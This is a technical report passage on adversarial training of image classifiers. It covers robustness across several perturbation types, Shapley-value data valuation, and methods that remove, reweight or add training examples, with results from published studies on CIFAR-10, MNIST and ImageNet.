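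Two conclusions passed this test. First, networks trained on elastic examples were more accurate against elastic attacks than against other types, and training with elastic limits of 4 or more raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other type. Second, training on $\ell_2$ examples gave slightly lower accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks than training on $\ell_\infty$ examples did, but higher accuracy against all other attacks.

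Geometry may explain part of the $\ell_2$ result. These images have 150,528 colour values, so changing every value by 1 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 388. This comparison pairs an $\ell_2$ limit of 300 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1. A network that withstood every $\ell_2$ change up to 300 would also withstand every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 0.77, but one that withstood every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 1 would be guaranteed to withstand $\ell_2$ changes only up to 1. Real networks don't fully withstand either set, and the argument doesn't cover elastic attacks, but it is consistent with a small loss on $\ell_\infty$ and a larger gain elsewhere.

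### A case where two kinds of robustness exclude each other

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh ask whether such conflicts are avoidable. They analyse a simple task with labels $y = \pm 1$, one strong feature and many weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

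An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a limit of $2\eta$ can shift all the weak features until they look like those of the opposite label, but it barely moves $x_0$. An $\ell_1$ attack with a limit of 2 can flip $x_0$ but barely changes the sum of the weak features.

With invented values of $d = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 2$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, $\eta = 0.02$. A classifier that reads only $x_0$ is 95% accurate under the $\ell_\infty$ shift and 5% accurate when $x_0$ is flipped. A classifier that sums the weak features is 2.3% and 97.7% accurate, respectively. Each classifier's two accuracies add up to 100%, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that this holds for every classifier. The $\ell_\infty$ shift turns a positive input into one with a positive strong feature and negative weak ones, and the $\ell_1$ flip turns a negative input into exactly the same mixture. Any answer a classifier gives on this mixture is therefore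 right in one case and wrong in the other.

If data valuation uses the average accuracy under these two changes as its utility, every model scores 50%, the same as guessing, so no training example has any value.

They prove a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations or translations. A rotation or translation can move the strong feature to one of $N$ positions and hide it among the weak ones. The average error is then at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$. The theorems don't show that the conflict is unavoidable for images, which are far more complicated than this task.

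### Average and maximum training

With $n$ attacks $A_1, \dots, A_n$, one for each perturbation type, a developer can train on all the resulting examples or only on the worst one for each image:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, A_i(x), y), \qquad L_{\text{max}} = \max_i L(\theta, A_i(x), y).$$

The average objective is meant to reduce the mean error across perturbation types, and the maximum objective is meant to improve union accuracy. Both require running every attack on every image, so computation grows in proportion to the number of types.

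The table shows the percentage accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks on 1000 test digits, with perturbation limits of 0.3 for $\ell_\infty$, 10 for $\ell_1$ and 2 for $\ell_2$. In each figure, a digit counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of several attack algorithms.

| Training | $\ell_\infty$ test | $\ell_1$ test | $\ell_2$ test | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
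| Benign | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, average | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, maximum | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Training on either $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ examples, which allow large changes to a few pixels, protects against the other type but not against $\ell_\infty$. Training on all three types gives by far the best union accuracy, but it is still well below 71.8%, the lowest of the three matched results. A single network that equalled each specialist could reach a union accuracy of at most 71.8%.

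Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network learned filters that don't respond to a pixel until its brightness passes a threshold of about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a limit of 0.3 can't brighten them past that threshold. An $\ell_2$ attack can, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so a gradient-based search has no information about which pixels to brighten.

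The choice of test algorithm therefore determines whether $\ell_\infty$ examples look valuable against $\ell_2$ attacks. Training on them raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 10.4% to 78.4%, more than the 74.5% from training on $\ell_2$ examples. It lowered accuracy under the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, from 31.0% to 14.0%. When each digit is scored against the algorithm that works best on it, the gain is 2.8 points. Even networks trained on PGD-style attacks in all three norms learned the thresholds.

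The CIFAR-10 results are complete enough to compute Shapley values for kinds of data. Suppose a developer always has the benign images and may also train against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, an $\ell_1$ attack or both, using the maximum objective when training against both. The network trained only on benign images scores zero on all three tests. The accuracies below are Tramèr and Boneh's, for limits of 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) and 2000/255 ($\ell_1$), and the values in the last two columns are original to this report.

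| Test | $\ell_\infty$ training | $\ell_1$ training | Both | Value of $\ell_\infty$ data | Value of $\ell_1$ data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 71.0 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 41.65 | 24.05 |
| $\ell_1$ | 16.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 6.35 | 56.15 |
| Union | 16.4 | 53.1 | 61.1 | 12.2 | 48.9 |

On each single-type test, training data made with the same type of attack are worth more. But on the union test, where the attacker can use either type, the $\ell_1$ data are worth four times as much as the $\ell_\infty$ data, because training on $\ell_1$ attacks protects against $\ell_\infty$ attacks much better than the reverse. Adding $\ell_1$ attacks to $\ell_\infty$ training lowers $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by 5.3 points and raises union accuracy by 44.7 points. A developer who tested only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks would therefore reject the $\ell_1$ data, even though they help most on the union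 test.

Union accuracy doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who mixes perturbation types within one image. Tramèr and Boneh combined a scaled-down rotation and translation with a scaled-down $\ell_\infty$ change, and tested networks trained on both types. Accuracy fell from 83.8% under the union to 62.6% on MNIST, and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes on CIFAR-10 had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Against a linear classifier, a mixture of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes can't be stronger than the stronger of the two attacks, because its effect on the score is a weighted average of theirs. This limit doesn't hold for mixtures that include a rotation, because rotating the image changes which weights apply to its pixels.

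### Benchmarks for unforeseen attacks

The follow-up by Kang and colleagues introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for attacks that the developer didn't use in training. Its score for an attack type $A$ adds up a network's accuracy at six strengths and divides by what matched training achieves:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)},$$

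where ATA is the best accuracy reached by training on $A$ itself. The overall score averages this over $\ell_1$, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks (the last covers the image with wavy noise). Some of the results were:

| Training attack and limit | Benign accuracy (%) | $\ell_\infty$ score | $\ell_2$ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
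| $\ell_\infty$, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_2$, 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8, and $\ell_2$, 2400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Training on stronger $\ell_\infty$ examples kept improving the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks after the score against unforeseen attacks had started to fall. A valuation based on $\ell_\infty$ test attacks would therefore rank examples with a perturbation limit of 16 above those with a limit of 4, and a valuation based on the unforeseen attacks would rank them below.

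Adding a second type of perturbation to training helped little here. The best combination of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ training scored 50.9 on unforeseen attacks, compared with 50.7 for $\ell_2$ alone, and took twice the computation. Adding $\ell_\infty$ examples to strong $\ell_1$ training even lowered the $\ell_\infty$ score, from 59 to 44, and the $\ell_1$ score, from 87 to 62. At least part of that loss must come from the optimisation, because the same architecture reached both higher scores when trained on $\ell_1$ alone.

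Training on altered images can improve robustness even when the alterations aren't adversarial. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a ResNet-50's score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its benign accuracy. That is still less than half the score of $\ell_2$ adversarial training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen* (2019) describes a later edition of the benchmark, which has nineteen attacks outside the norm limits, eighteen of them new.

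*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 published defences on CIFAR-10 against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. It scores a defence by dividing its accuracy by that of a small ResNet-18 trained directly on the attack, so a score of 100 means that the defence does as well as the ResNet-18. The best average score was 67.76, from a defence trained on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ examples with extra images. A network trained on $\ell_2$ examples alone, with a million synthetic images added, came second with 65.44.

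All 16 defences did worse than random guessing on at least one of the 180 attacks, and the highest score any defence achieved on its worst attack was 3.30. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. No defence scored above 38.48 against elastic attacks or 50.35 against StAdv, which also moves pixels.

In separate experiments with a perceptual attack, Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst one, and that elastic attacks caused the decline. Extra synthetic images also raised the average but left the worst score about the same.

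### Choosing among 21 attacks during training

When there are many types of perturbation, a developer may not have enough compute to train on all of them at every step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, considered 21 attacks, three with norm limits and 18 that imitate effects such as fog, blur and compression or follow human perception. To measure which types help or harm one another, they first took a CIFAR-10 network already trained on $\ell_\infty$ examples, fine-tuned it for three epochs on each type in turn, and recorded the change in accuracy against the others.

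Training on Gabor examples improved accuracy against the widest range of attacks, including norm-limited and elastic ones. Training on $\ell_1$-limited examples also helped, particularly against geometric and weather effects. Training on JPEG or "wood" examples lowered accuracy against many other types of attack. The effects were often asymmetric. For example, training on $\ell_\infty$ examples improved accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks, but training on $\ell_2$ examples reduced accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

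The changes in the main matrix add up to −0.355, so losses outweighed gains. That total includes the effect of training on each type on results for that same type, which was usually positive but was negative for the "pixel" attack. The fine-tuning runs appear to have been done one after another on the same network. If so, some of the losses may be earlier gains wearing off, and a different order could give a different matrix. Three epochs is also short, and Wang and colleagues suggest that instability early in fine-tuning may explain why training on a type could worsen results for that same type.

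The training method CAS treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, the standard model of a gambler learning which slot machine pays best. At each step it picks one attack at random, with probabilities that favour attacks with high rewards and attacks it has rarely tried. The reward combines how fast an attack's own loss has been falling with an estimate of the attack's effect on the other losses, so the reward is a rough running valuation of each type of data.

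For example, suppose the $\ell_2$ loss falls from 1.2 to 1.0 between two $\ell_2$ steps, and Gabor accounts for three of the ten steps in the interval. With equal importance weights, Gabor receives a credit of $0.3 \times \log(1.2/1.0)$, or about 0.055. Because this rule divides credit by frequency, an attack that contributed nothing in that interval receives as much as an equally frequent one that caused the whole improvement.

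On CIFAR-10, CAS raised the weighted average accuracy over the 21 attacks from 33.5% to 51.8%. Picking attacks at random with fixed probabilities gave 51.4%, so most of the benefit came from training on many types of attack. The difference between the two methods was about the size of the variation between runs. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the difference was larger, with 57.8% for CAS and 55.9% for random picking. The average objective reached 51.5% on CIFAR-10 but took about 20 times as long to train, because it ran all 21 attacks at every step.

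### How much of the matched gain other data supply

To put these experiments on a common scale, each value in the table is the improvement from unmatched adversarial training divided by the improvement from matched training. Both improvements are relative to a network with no adversarial training. The ImageNet values use the strength-averaged scores and the best published training strength.

| Dataset | Training type | Test type | Share of matched gain |
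|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 89% |
| MNIST | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | 84% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 75% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Elastic | $\ell_\infty$ | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | 25% |
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation and translation | $\ell_\infty$ | 0% |

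In every row, training on the perturbation type used in the test improves robustness more than training on another type. The other type supplies nearly all of this matched gain in some rows and none of it in others. Which type is used for training and which for testing matters as much as which two types are paired. On CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ examples supply three quarters of the matched gain against $\ell_\infty$, while $\ell_\infty$ examples supply only a quarter of the matched gain against $\ell_1$. The share also depends on the dataset and the perturbation limits, so a share measured on MNIST is a poor predictor of the share on photographs.

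None of the rows is clearly negative, although both elastic training and the bandit study produced losses, because those losses were measured from a different baseline. Strong elastic training scored 31 against $\ell_\infty$, which is worse than the 37 from milder elastic training but much better than the 7.3 from benign training. The JPEG and wood examples reduced the robustness of a network that had already been trained on $\ell_\infty$ examples. The same examples might have had a positive value if added to benign data alone, so a developer who wants to extend an existing defence needs to measure their effect on that defence, including its accuracy under the original attack.

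## Selecting, weighting and removing training examples

A developer with limited time may want to train on fewer examples, or to attack only some of them. Choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values is simple, but it treats a subset's usefulness as the sum of its examples' individual values, when usefulness also depends on how the examples interact.

### When Data Shapley picks a good subset

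Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, proved that Data Shapley, which scores training data with Shapley values, can fail badly at selection. If the utility function can take any form, no method that uses only the Shapley values is guaranteed to compare two subsets better than guessing. There are $2^N - 1$ non-empty subsets but only $N$ Shapley values, so very different utility functions can produce the same values.

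Their example of this is easy to adapt to attacks. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of benign, FGSM and elastic inputs, and a developer can use only two of three training sets. If each training set covers a different third of the test, every set has a Shapley value of 1/3, and any pair gives an accuracy of 2/3. Now suppose two of the sets are duplicates that both cover the benign and FGSM inputs, and the third covers the elastic inputs. Every set still has a value of 1/3. Training on both duplicates gives an accuracy of 2/3, but training on one duplicate and the elastic set gives 1.

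Choosing examples by Shapley value can even do worse than choosing at random. Suppose the earlier invented case, with a benign example $b$ and two near-identical adversarial examples $a$ and $a'$, also includes a near-copy of $b$. Benign examples alone give a utility of 0.5, adversarial examples alone give 0.2, and any mixture gives 0.8. Each benign example then has a Shapley value of 0.275, and each adversarial one has 0.125. A developer who keeps the two highest-valued examples gets both benign ones and a utility of 0.5, while a random pair averages 0.65.

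Data Shapley finds the best subset when the data divide into good and bad examples, replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the utility (whatever else is in the training set), and the developer keeps exactly as many examples as there are good ones. It also finds the best subset of any size when the utility depends only on a sum of fixed weights, one for each example, and never falls as that sum rises. Benign and adversarial examples can easily violate both sets of conditions, because each kind may be most useful when the other is already present.

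Wang and colleagues tested the theory with logistic regression on datasets with different numbers of flipped labels. With no flipped labels, the subsets with the highest Shapley values were about as good as random ones and much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. With many flipped labels, the subsets with the highest values matched or beat the best random subset. Data Shapley is therefore better suited to finding damaged examples than to choosing a mix of benign and adversarial ones.

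### Removing the hardest examples

Removing a group of examples and retraining the network measures their joint effect directly. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, chose which examples to remove by a score called learning stability. It is the share of training epochs in which the network classifies an example correctly under attack:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : f_t(x+\delta) = y\}\big|,$$

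where $f_t$ is the network at epoch $t$, $T$ is the number of epochs, and 10-step PGD supplies $\delta$. They averaged the rankings from ten training runs of 160 epochs each. Rankings were similar across architectures and training methods. The least stable images tended to look ambiguous, but manual inspection suggested that wrong labels were not the main cause.

Dong and colleagues then removed the least stable examples first and retrained from scratch, using an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. With PGD training, they could remove up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy under AutoAttack. Removing random examples lowered accuracy rapidly. On CIFAR-10, removing only the least stable examples raised accuracy.

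Removing the least stable 20% of training examples helped small networks most, helped less as the networks grew deeper, and harmed a large one, WRN-34-10. An example that a small network can't learn robustly may therefore still be useful to a larger one.

Unstable examples also contributed to robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust test accuracy late in training rather than a sudden collapse. On CIFAR-10, the decline disappeared after Dong and colleagues removed about 30% of the examples with PGD training, or 50% with TRADES. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that minimises

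$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

where $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the network's predicted probabilities for the benign and attacked versions of an input, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much they differ. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on robustness.

Whether the hard examples seem valuable depends on the test attack, even within one perturbation type. Networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 were about 2 points more accurate under PGD than networks trained without the least stable 20%, and running PGD for 1000 steps did not remove this advantage. The full dataset gave no clear advantage under Square Attack or RayS, neither of which uses gradients, and could do slightly worse under AutoAttack and transferred attacks. Dong and colleagues suspect that the regions of allowed perturbations around hard examples from different classes overlap.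 Fitting these regions would distort the loss surface and make it harder for PGD to find the worst perturbation.

Hard examples help ordinary training, so removing them lowers benign accuracy. Dong and colleagues therefore present removal as a way to study training rather than as a method to adopt.

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, turned the idea into a selection method, EasyCore. It builds a coreset, a small subset meant to stand in for the full dataset, from the examples with the lowest average input gradient over training. Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, an attack can raise the loss only a little when the gradient is small, so EasyCore also favours examples that are hard to attack. Compared with other coreset methods, rather than with training on the full dataset, it raised adversarial accuracy by up to 7% under ordinary training and up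 to 5% under TRADES.

### Attacking fewer examples

Removing data can also save time, because adversarial training attacks every remaining example. In *Less is More*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted two selection methods to adversarial training. Adv-GLISTER looks for the subset that produces the lowest loss on attacked validation images. Adv-GRAD-MATCH looks for a weighted subset whose gradients on attacked images match those of the full dataset. Both choose a new subset every 20 epochs.

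The table shows percentage accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and tested at a limit of 8/255. Bullet-Train is an earlier method that keeps all the data but varies how much computation it spends on each example.

| Training | Benign | PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 82.7 | 51.8 | 49.1 | 416 |
| Full dataset, Bullet-Train | 84.6 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 193 |
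| 30% of data, Adv-GLISTER | 77.6 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 121 |
| 30% of data, Adv-GRAD-MATCH | 75.7 | 46.0 | 42.2 | 138 |

Both subsets in *Less is More* lost about 7 points of accuracy under AutoAttack and at least 5 points on benign images, although the abstract claims similar or superior accuracy. Bullet-Train more than halved the training time and lost only 1.1 points under AutoAttack. On this evidence, attacking some examples less is a better tradeoff than dropping most of them, unless the developer needs the full threefold saving.

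Li and colleagues also report no results for a random 30% of the data, which would be an important control for the selection methods. They mention an earlier method for pruning by loss that did worse than random sampling, so the selection methods might not beat this control.

Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, used all the data for ordinary training but generated adversarial examples from only part of it. To choose that part, they changed each pixel by a random amount of up to 60 brightness levels, or drew a few lines across the image, and selected the images whose predicted label changed. These made up 30 to 40% of the training set, and the selection was repeated every four epochs. Every third update was adversarial training on the selected images, and the other updates were ordinary training on the full dataset.

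On CIFAR-10, this reduced training time from 49.7 to 25.1 hours and robust accuracy from 86.1% to 85.5%. On ImageNet, training time fell from 64.1 to 53.5 hours and robust accuracy fell from 83.5% to 81.8%, where an image counted as correct if the true label was among the model's five most likely labels. On MNIST, training was 3.5 times faster and robust accuracy rose by one percentage point.

Gupta and Narayan give the perturbation limit for each test but do not name the attack algorithm. At their CIFAR-10 limit of 4/255, the TRADES network that Li and colleagues trained on the full data scored 69.2% under 50-step PGD. Gupta and Narayan's network scored 17 points higher, and its larger size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so their test attack was probably weak. If they tested with FGSM, which they name as their training attack, the result would be weak evidence of robustness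 to PGD.

Choosing examples after attacking them saves much less time. Mendonça and colleagues attacked half of each batch, then updated the network only on the half of the combined batch with the highest loss. Because PGD still had to attack the same number of images, total training time fell by only about 2%, from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds. In their CIFAR-10 tests, this method beat training on the most stable half of the data by Dong and colleagues' measure, particularly on benign accuracy. But Mendonça and colleagues tested robustness only with PGD, the attack under which hard examples look most valuable.

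### Giving misclassified examples more weight

A developer can change how much each example contributes to the loss instead of removing examples. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) emphasises examples that the network gets wrong even before an attack. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the experiment behind it. MART's developers trained a network with 10-step PGD and found that it misclassified 13% of its training examples. When they left these examples unaltered during adversarial training, robustness dropped drastically. Leaving the same number of correctly classified examples unaltered had only a slight effect.

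*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the resulting objective as

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \gamma\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

with $\gamma = 6$. The BCE term is the usual loss on the attacked input plus a penalty on the most likely wrong label, according to the survey. The other term is the TRADES penalty, with a weight that falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct label $y$. If the network gives $y$ a probability of 0.9 on the benign input, the penalty has a weight of 0.6. At a probability of 0.3, the weight is 4.2.

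*A3T* (2022) takes nearly the opposite view of misclassified examples. It argues that the network can't fit them because examples of another class lie nearby, and proposes training on lower-loss versions of them to reduce their effect on the decision boundary.

The MART experiment left examples unaltered instead of removing them, which can explain why it seems to conflict with the finding that a developer can remove many hard examples with little harm. A network that trains on an ambiguous benign image can still bend its decision boundary to fit that image, without learning to resist attacks around it. Removing the image also removes the pressure to fit it.

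### Weighting examples by how long they withstand PGD

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, proposed GAIRAT, which gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary. They argued that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example. As training progresses, a growing majority of examples are hard to attack, and these can outweigh the vulnerable ones that would do more to adjust the boundary.

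GAIRAT estimates an example's distance from the boundary by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps it withstands before the network misclassifies it. With at most $K$ steps, one version of the weight is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ shifts the weights up or down, and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in TRADES. With $\lambda = 0$ and $K = 10$, an example that withstands three steps has a weight of 0.98, one that withstands seven has a weight of 0.02, and one that withstands all ten has a weight of about 0.00005. Training rescales the weights within each batch, and it can start with equal weights because early estimates of the boundary are unreliable.

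On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT's reported accuracy under 20-step PGD was 53.8%, compared with 46.7% for standard adversarial training. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the GAIRAT network and attacked it with a version of PGD that multiplies the logits by 10 before computing the loss. Its accuracy fell to 43.9%, or 43.3% with more steps and restarts. The same multiplication weakened the attack against a network with standard adversarial training, whose lowest accuracy under any of these attacks was 46.1%. GAIRAT's 7-point lead under ordinary PGD became a deficit of almost 3 points when each network faced the strongest attack against it. Running ordinary PGD for 200 steps barely revealed the problem.

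Dong and colleagues found a larger reversal with a ResNet-18. The table shows percentage accuracy for GAIRAT and MART beside the methods they modify, PGD training and TRADES.

| Test attack | PGD training | GAIRAT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.1 | 59.5 | 52.6 | 53.8 |
| PGD, 1000 steps | 51.0 | 59.3 | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| AutoAttack | 48.1 | 32.3 | 48.6 | 46.6 |
| Square Attack | 56.2 | 42.0 | 55.2 | 52.8 |
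| RayS | 56.9 | 44.2 | 55.6 | 53.5 |
| Transferred PGD, 1000 steps | 62.2 | 58.1 | 63.2 | 60.7 |

GAIRAT shows two of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Square Attack did far more damage than 1000 steps of PGD, and transferred PGD did slightly more than PGD computed on the network itself. MART's reversal is much smaller, but it also appears in Li and colleagues' experiments, where MART was 0.8 points ahead of TRADES under PGD and 2.1 points behind under AutoAttack.

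(Hitaj and colleagues note that a GAIRAT network trained with additional pseudo-labelled images scored 59% under AutoAttack. The weighting therefore doesn't always fail this badly, but the extra data make it impossible to tell how much the weighting contributed.)

### Why the weights can hide a weakness

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to masked gradients, which multiplying the logits restores. The gradient formula suggests how this could work. If an attacker multiplies the logits $Z_k$ by $\alpha$, the gradient of the loss is

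$$\nabla_x L = \alpha \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(\nabla_x Z_k - \nabla_x Z_y),$$

where the probabilities $p_k$ also depend on $\alpha$. The factor in front makes no difference to PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient. What matters is how the attack divides its effort among the wrong labels.

In an invented example with ten labels, the correct label has a logit of 1, its closest rival has 0.8 and the other eight have 0. Without scaling, the closest rival receives 22% of the total weight on wrong labels, so most of the weight goes to labels that are unlikely to overtake the correct one. With $\alpha = 10$, the closest rival receives 99.7%. Attacks that directly target the margin between the correct label and its closest rival, including one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack, avoid the problem without scaling.

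GAIRAT could plausibly encourage such small differences between logits. Once an example withstands every PGD step, its weight drops almost to zero, so training does little to widen the correct label's lead. If PGD fails to break an example that a stronger attack could break, GAIRAT treats the example as safe and nearly removes it from training, whereas ordinary adversarial training would still count its full loss. Testing with ordinary PGD then repeats the mistake, because it misses the same attacks as the PGD used to set the weights.

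The general problem is that the same attack is used to generate the training examples, set their weights and measure the result. On the same ResNet-18, the GAIRAT weights would count as a 7-point improvement in a data valuation that used PGD accuracy as its utility, but as a 16-point loss in one that used AutoAttack accuracy.

### Treating easy and hard examples differently

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, tried to reconcile these conflicting methods by separating benign accuracy from robustness. They scored each example by a running average of the probability the network assigned to its correct label under attack. They called the lowest-scoring 30% accuracy-crucial and the highest-scoring 30% robustness-crucial.

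They then trained with TRADES and, from epoch 50, changed the weight of either the benign loss or the robustness penalty for one group at a time. Increasing the weight of the benign loss on the hard, accuracy-crucial examples improved benign accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. The same change on the easy examples had little effect. Reducing the weight of the robustness penalty on hard examples gained more benign accuracy and lost less robustness than reducing it on easy ones. Increasing that weight on easy examples gained more robustness and lost less accuracy than increasing it on hard ones.

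They therefore recommend asking for more robustness on examples that are already easy to defend and less on hard ones, which is almost the reverse of GAIRAT's approach. In TRADES, they rank all the examples and raise $\lambda$ steadily from the hardest to the easiest. In single-step training, they raise the attack step size in the same way.

With randomised FGSM training on CIFAR-10, this prevented catastrophic overfitting for the full 100 epochs and raised benign accuracy from 76.1% to 89.2%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.3%, compared with 38.9% for the original network's best checkpoint before it collapsed. GradAlign, a single-step method that already prevents the collapse, improved from 42.3% to 44.3% under 50-step PGD and from 38.4% to 40.6% under AutoAttack. Unlike GAIRAT's gain, this gain was as large under AutoAttack, the stronger test, as under PGD. The improvements Ge and colleagues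 report for TRADES itself are less reliable because they were measured with 20-step PGD.

### Attacks that played no part in the selection

Several of these studies test their selections against attack algorithms they did not use when choosing examples. For example, Dong and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues (for single-step training) all used AutoAttack. When results agree across such tests, a selection's apparent benefit is less likely to come from a flaw in one algorithm.

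However, all of these tests use an $\ell_\infty$ limit, and none measures whether a subset or set of weights chosen under that limit also works against $\ell_2$, elastic or colour changes. Kang and colleagues found that the strongest $\ell_\infty$ training was not the best preparation for unforeseen attacks, which gives reason to doubt it. An image that looks worthless under an $\ell_\infty$ attack might still help a network learn about distortions of shape. A small extension of the removal experiment could test this by training one network on the most stable examples and another on an equally large random subset, then attacking both with perturbation types not used in the scoring.

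## Adding benign, unlabelled and generated data

Some of the largest gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have come from adding training images rather than selecting or reweighting existing ones. The added images are benign, and they help because adversarial training generates a new attack from each one every time it appears.

### The same images with and without attacks

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 labelled images in CIFAR-10. A classifier trained normally on the labelled images gave each photograph a pseudo-label, its best guess at the class. The researchers then trained one network normally and another with TRADES, which attacks every image during training. The table shows percentage accuracy, with PGD perturbations limited to 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ norm.

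| Training | Benign test | PGD test |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images, attacked | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Labelled and extra images, unaltered | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| Labelled and extra images, attacked | 89.7 | 62.5 |

The extra photographs therefore add 7.1 points under PGD if they are adversarially perturbed during training, and otherwise add nothing. This limits the MNIST finding that benign examples lost value as tests became more adversarial, because the benign digits in that valuation were left unaltered during training. In adversarial training, a benign image can be valuable even if every test input is attacked.

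### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that a robust classifier can need many more examples than an ordinary one. In their Gaussian model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d$ coordinates:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}.$$

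The learner averages the training examples into a weight vector $w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$ and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. If the constant $c$ is small enough, a single example brings the benign error below 1%. Keeping the error below 1% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack takes up to the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, for attack limits $\epsilon$ between $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$. A proof also shows that no learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, and $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$, the expected robust error is close to one half.

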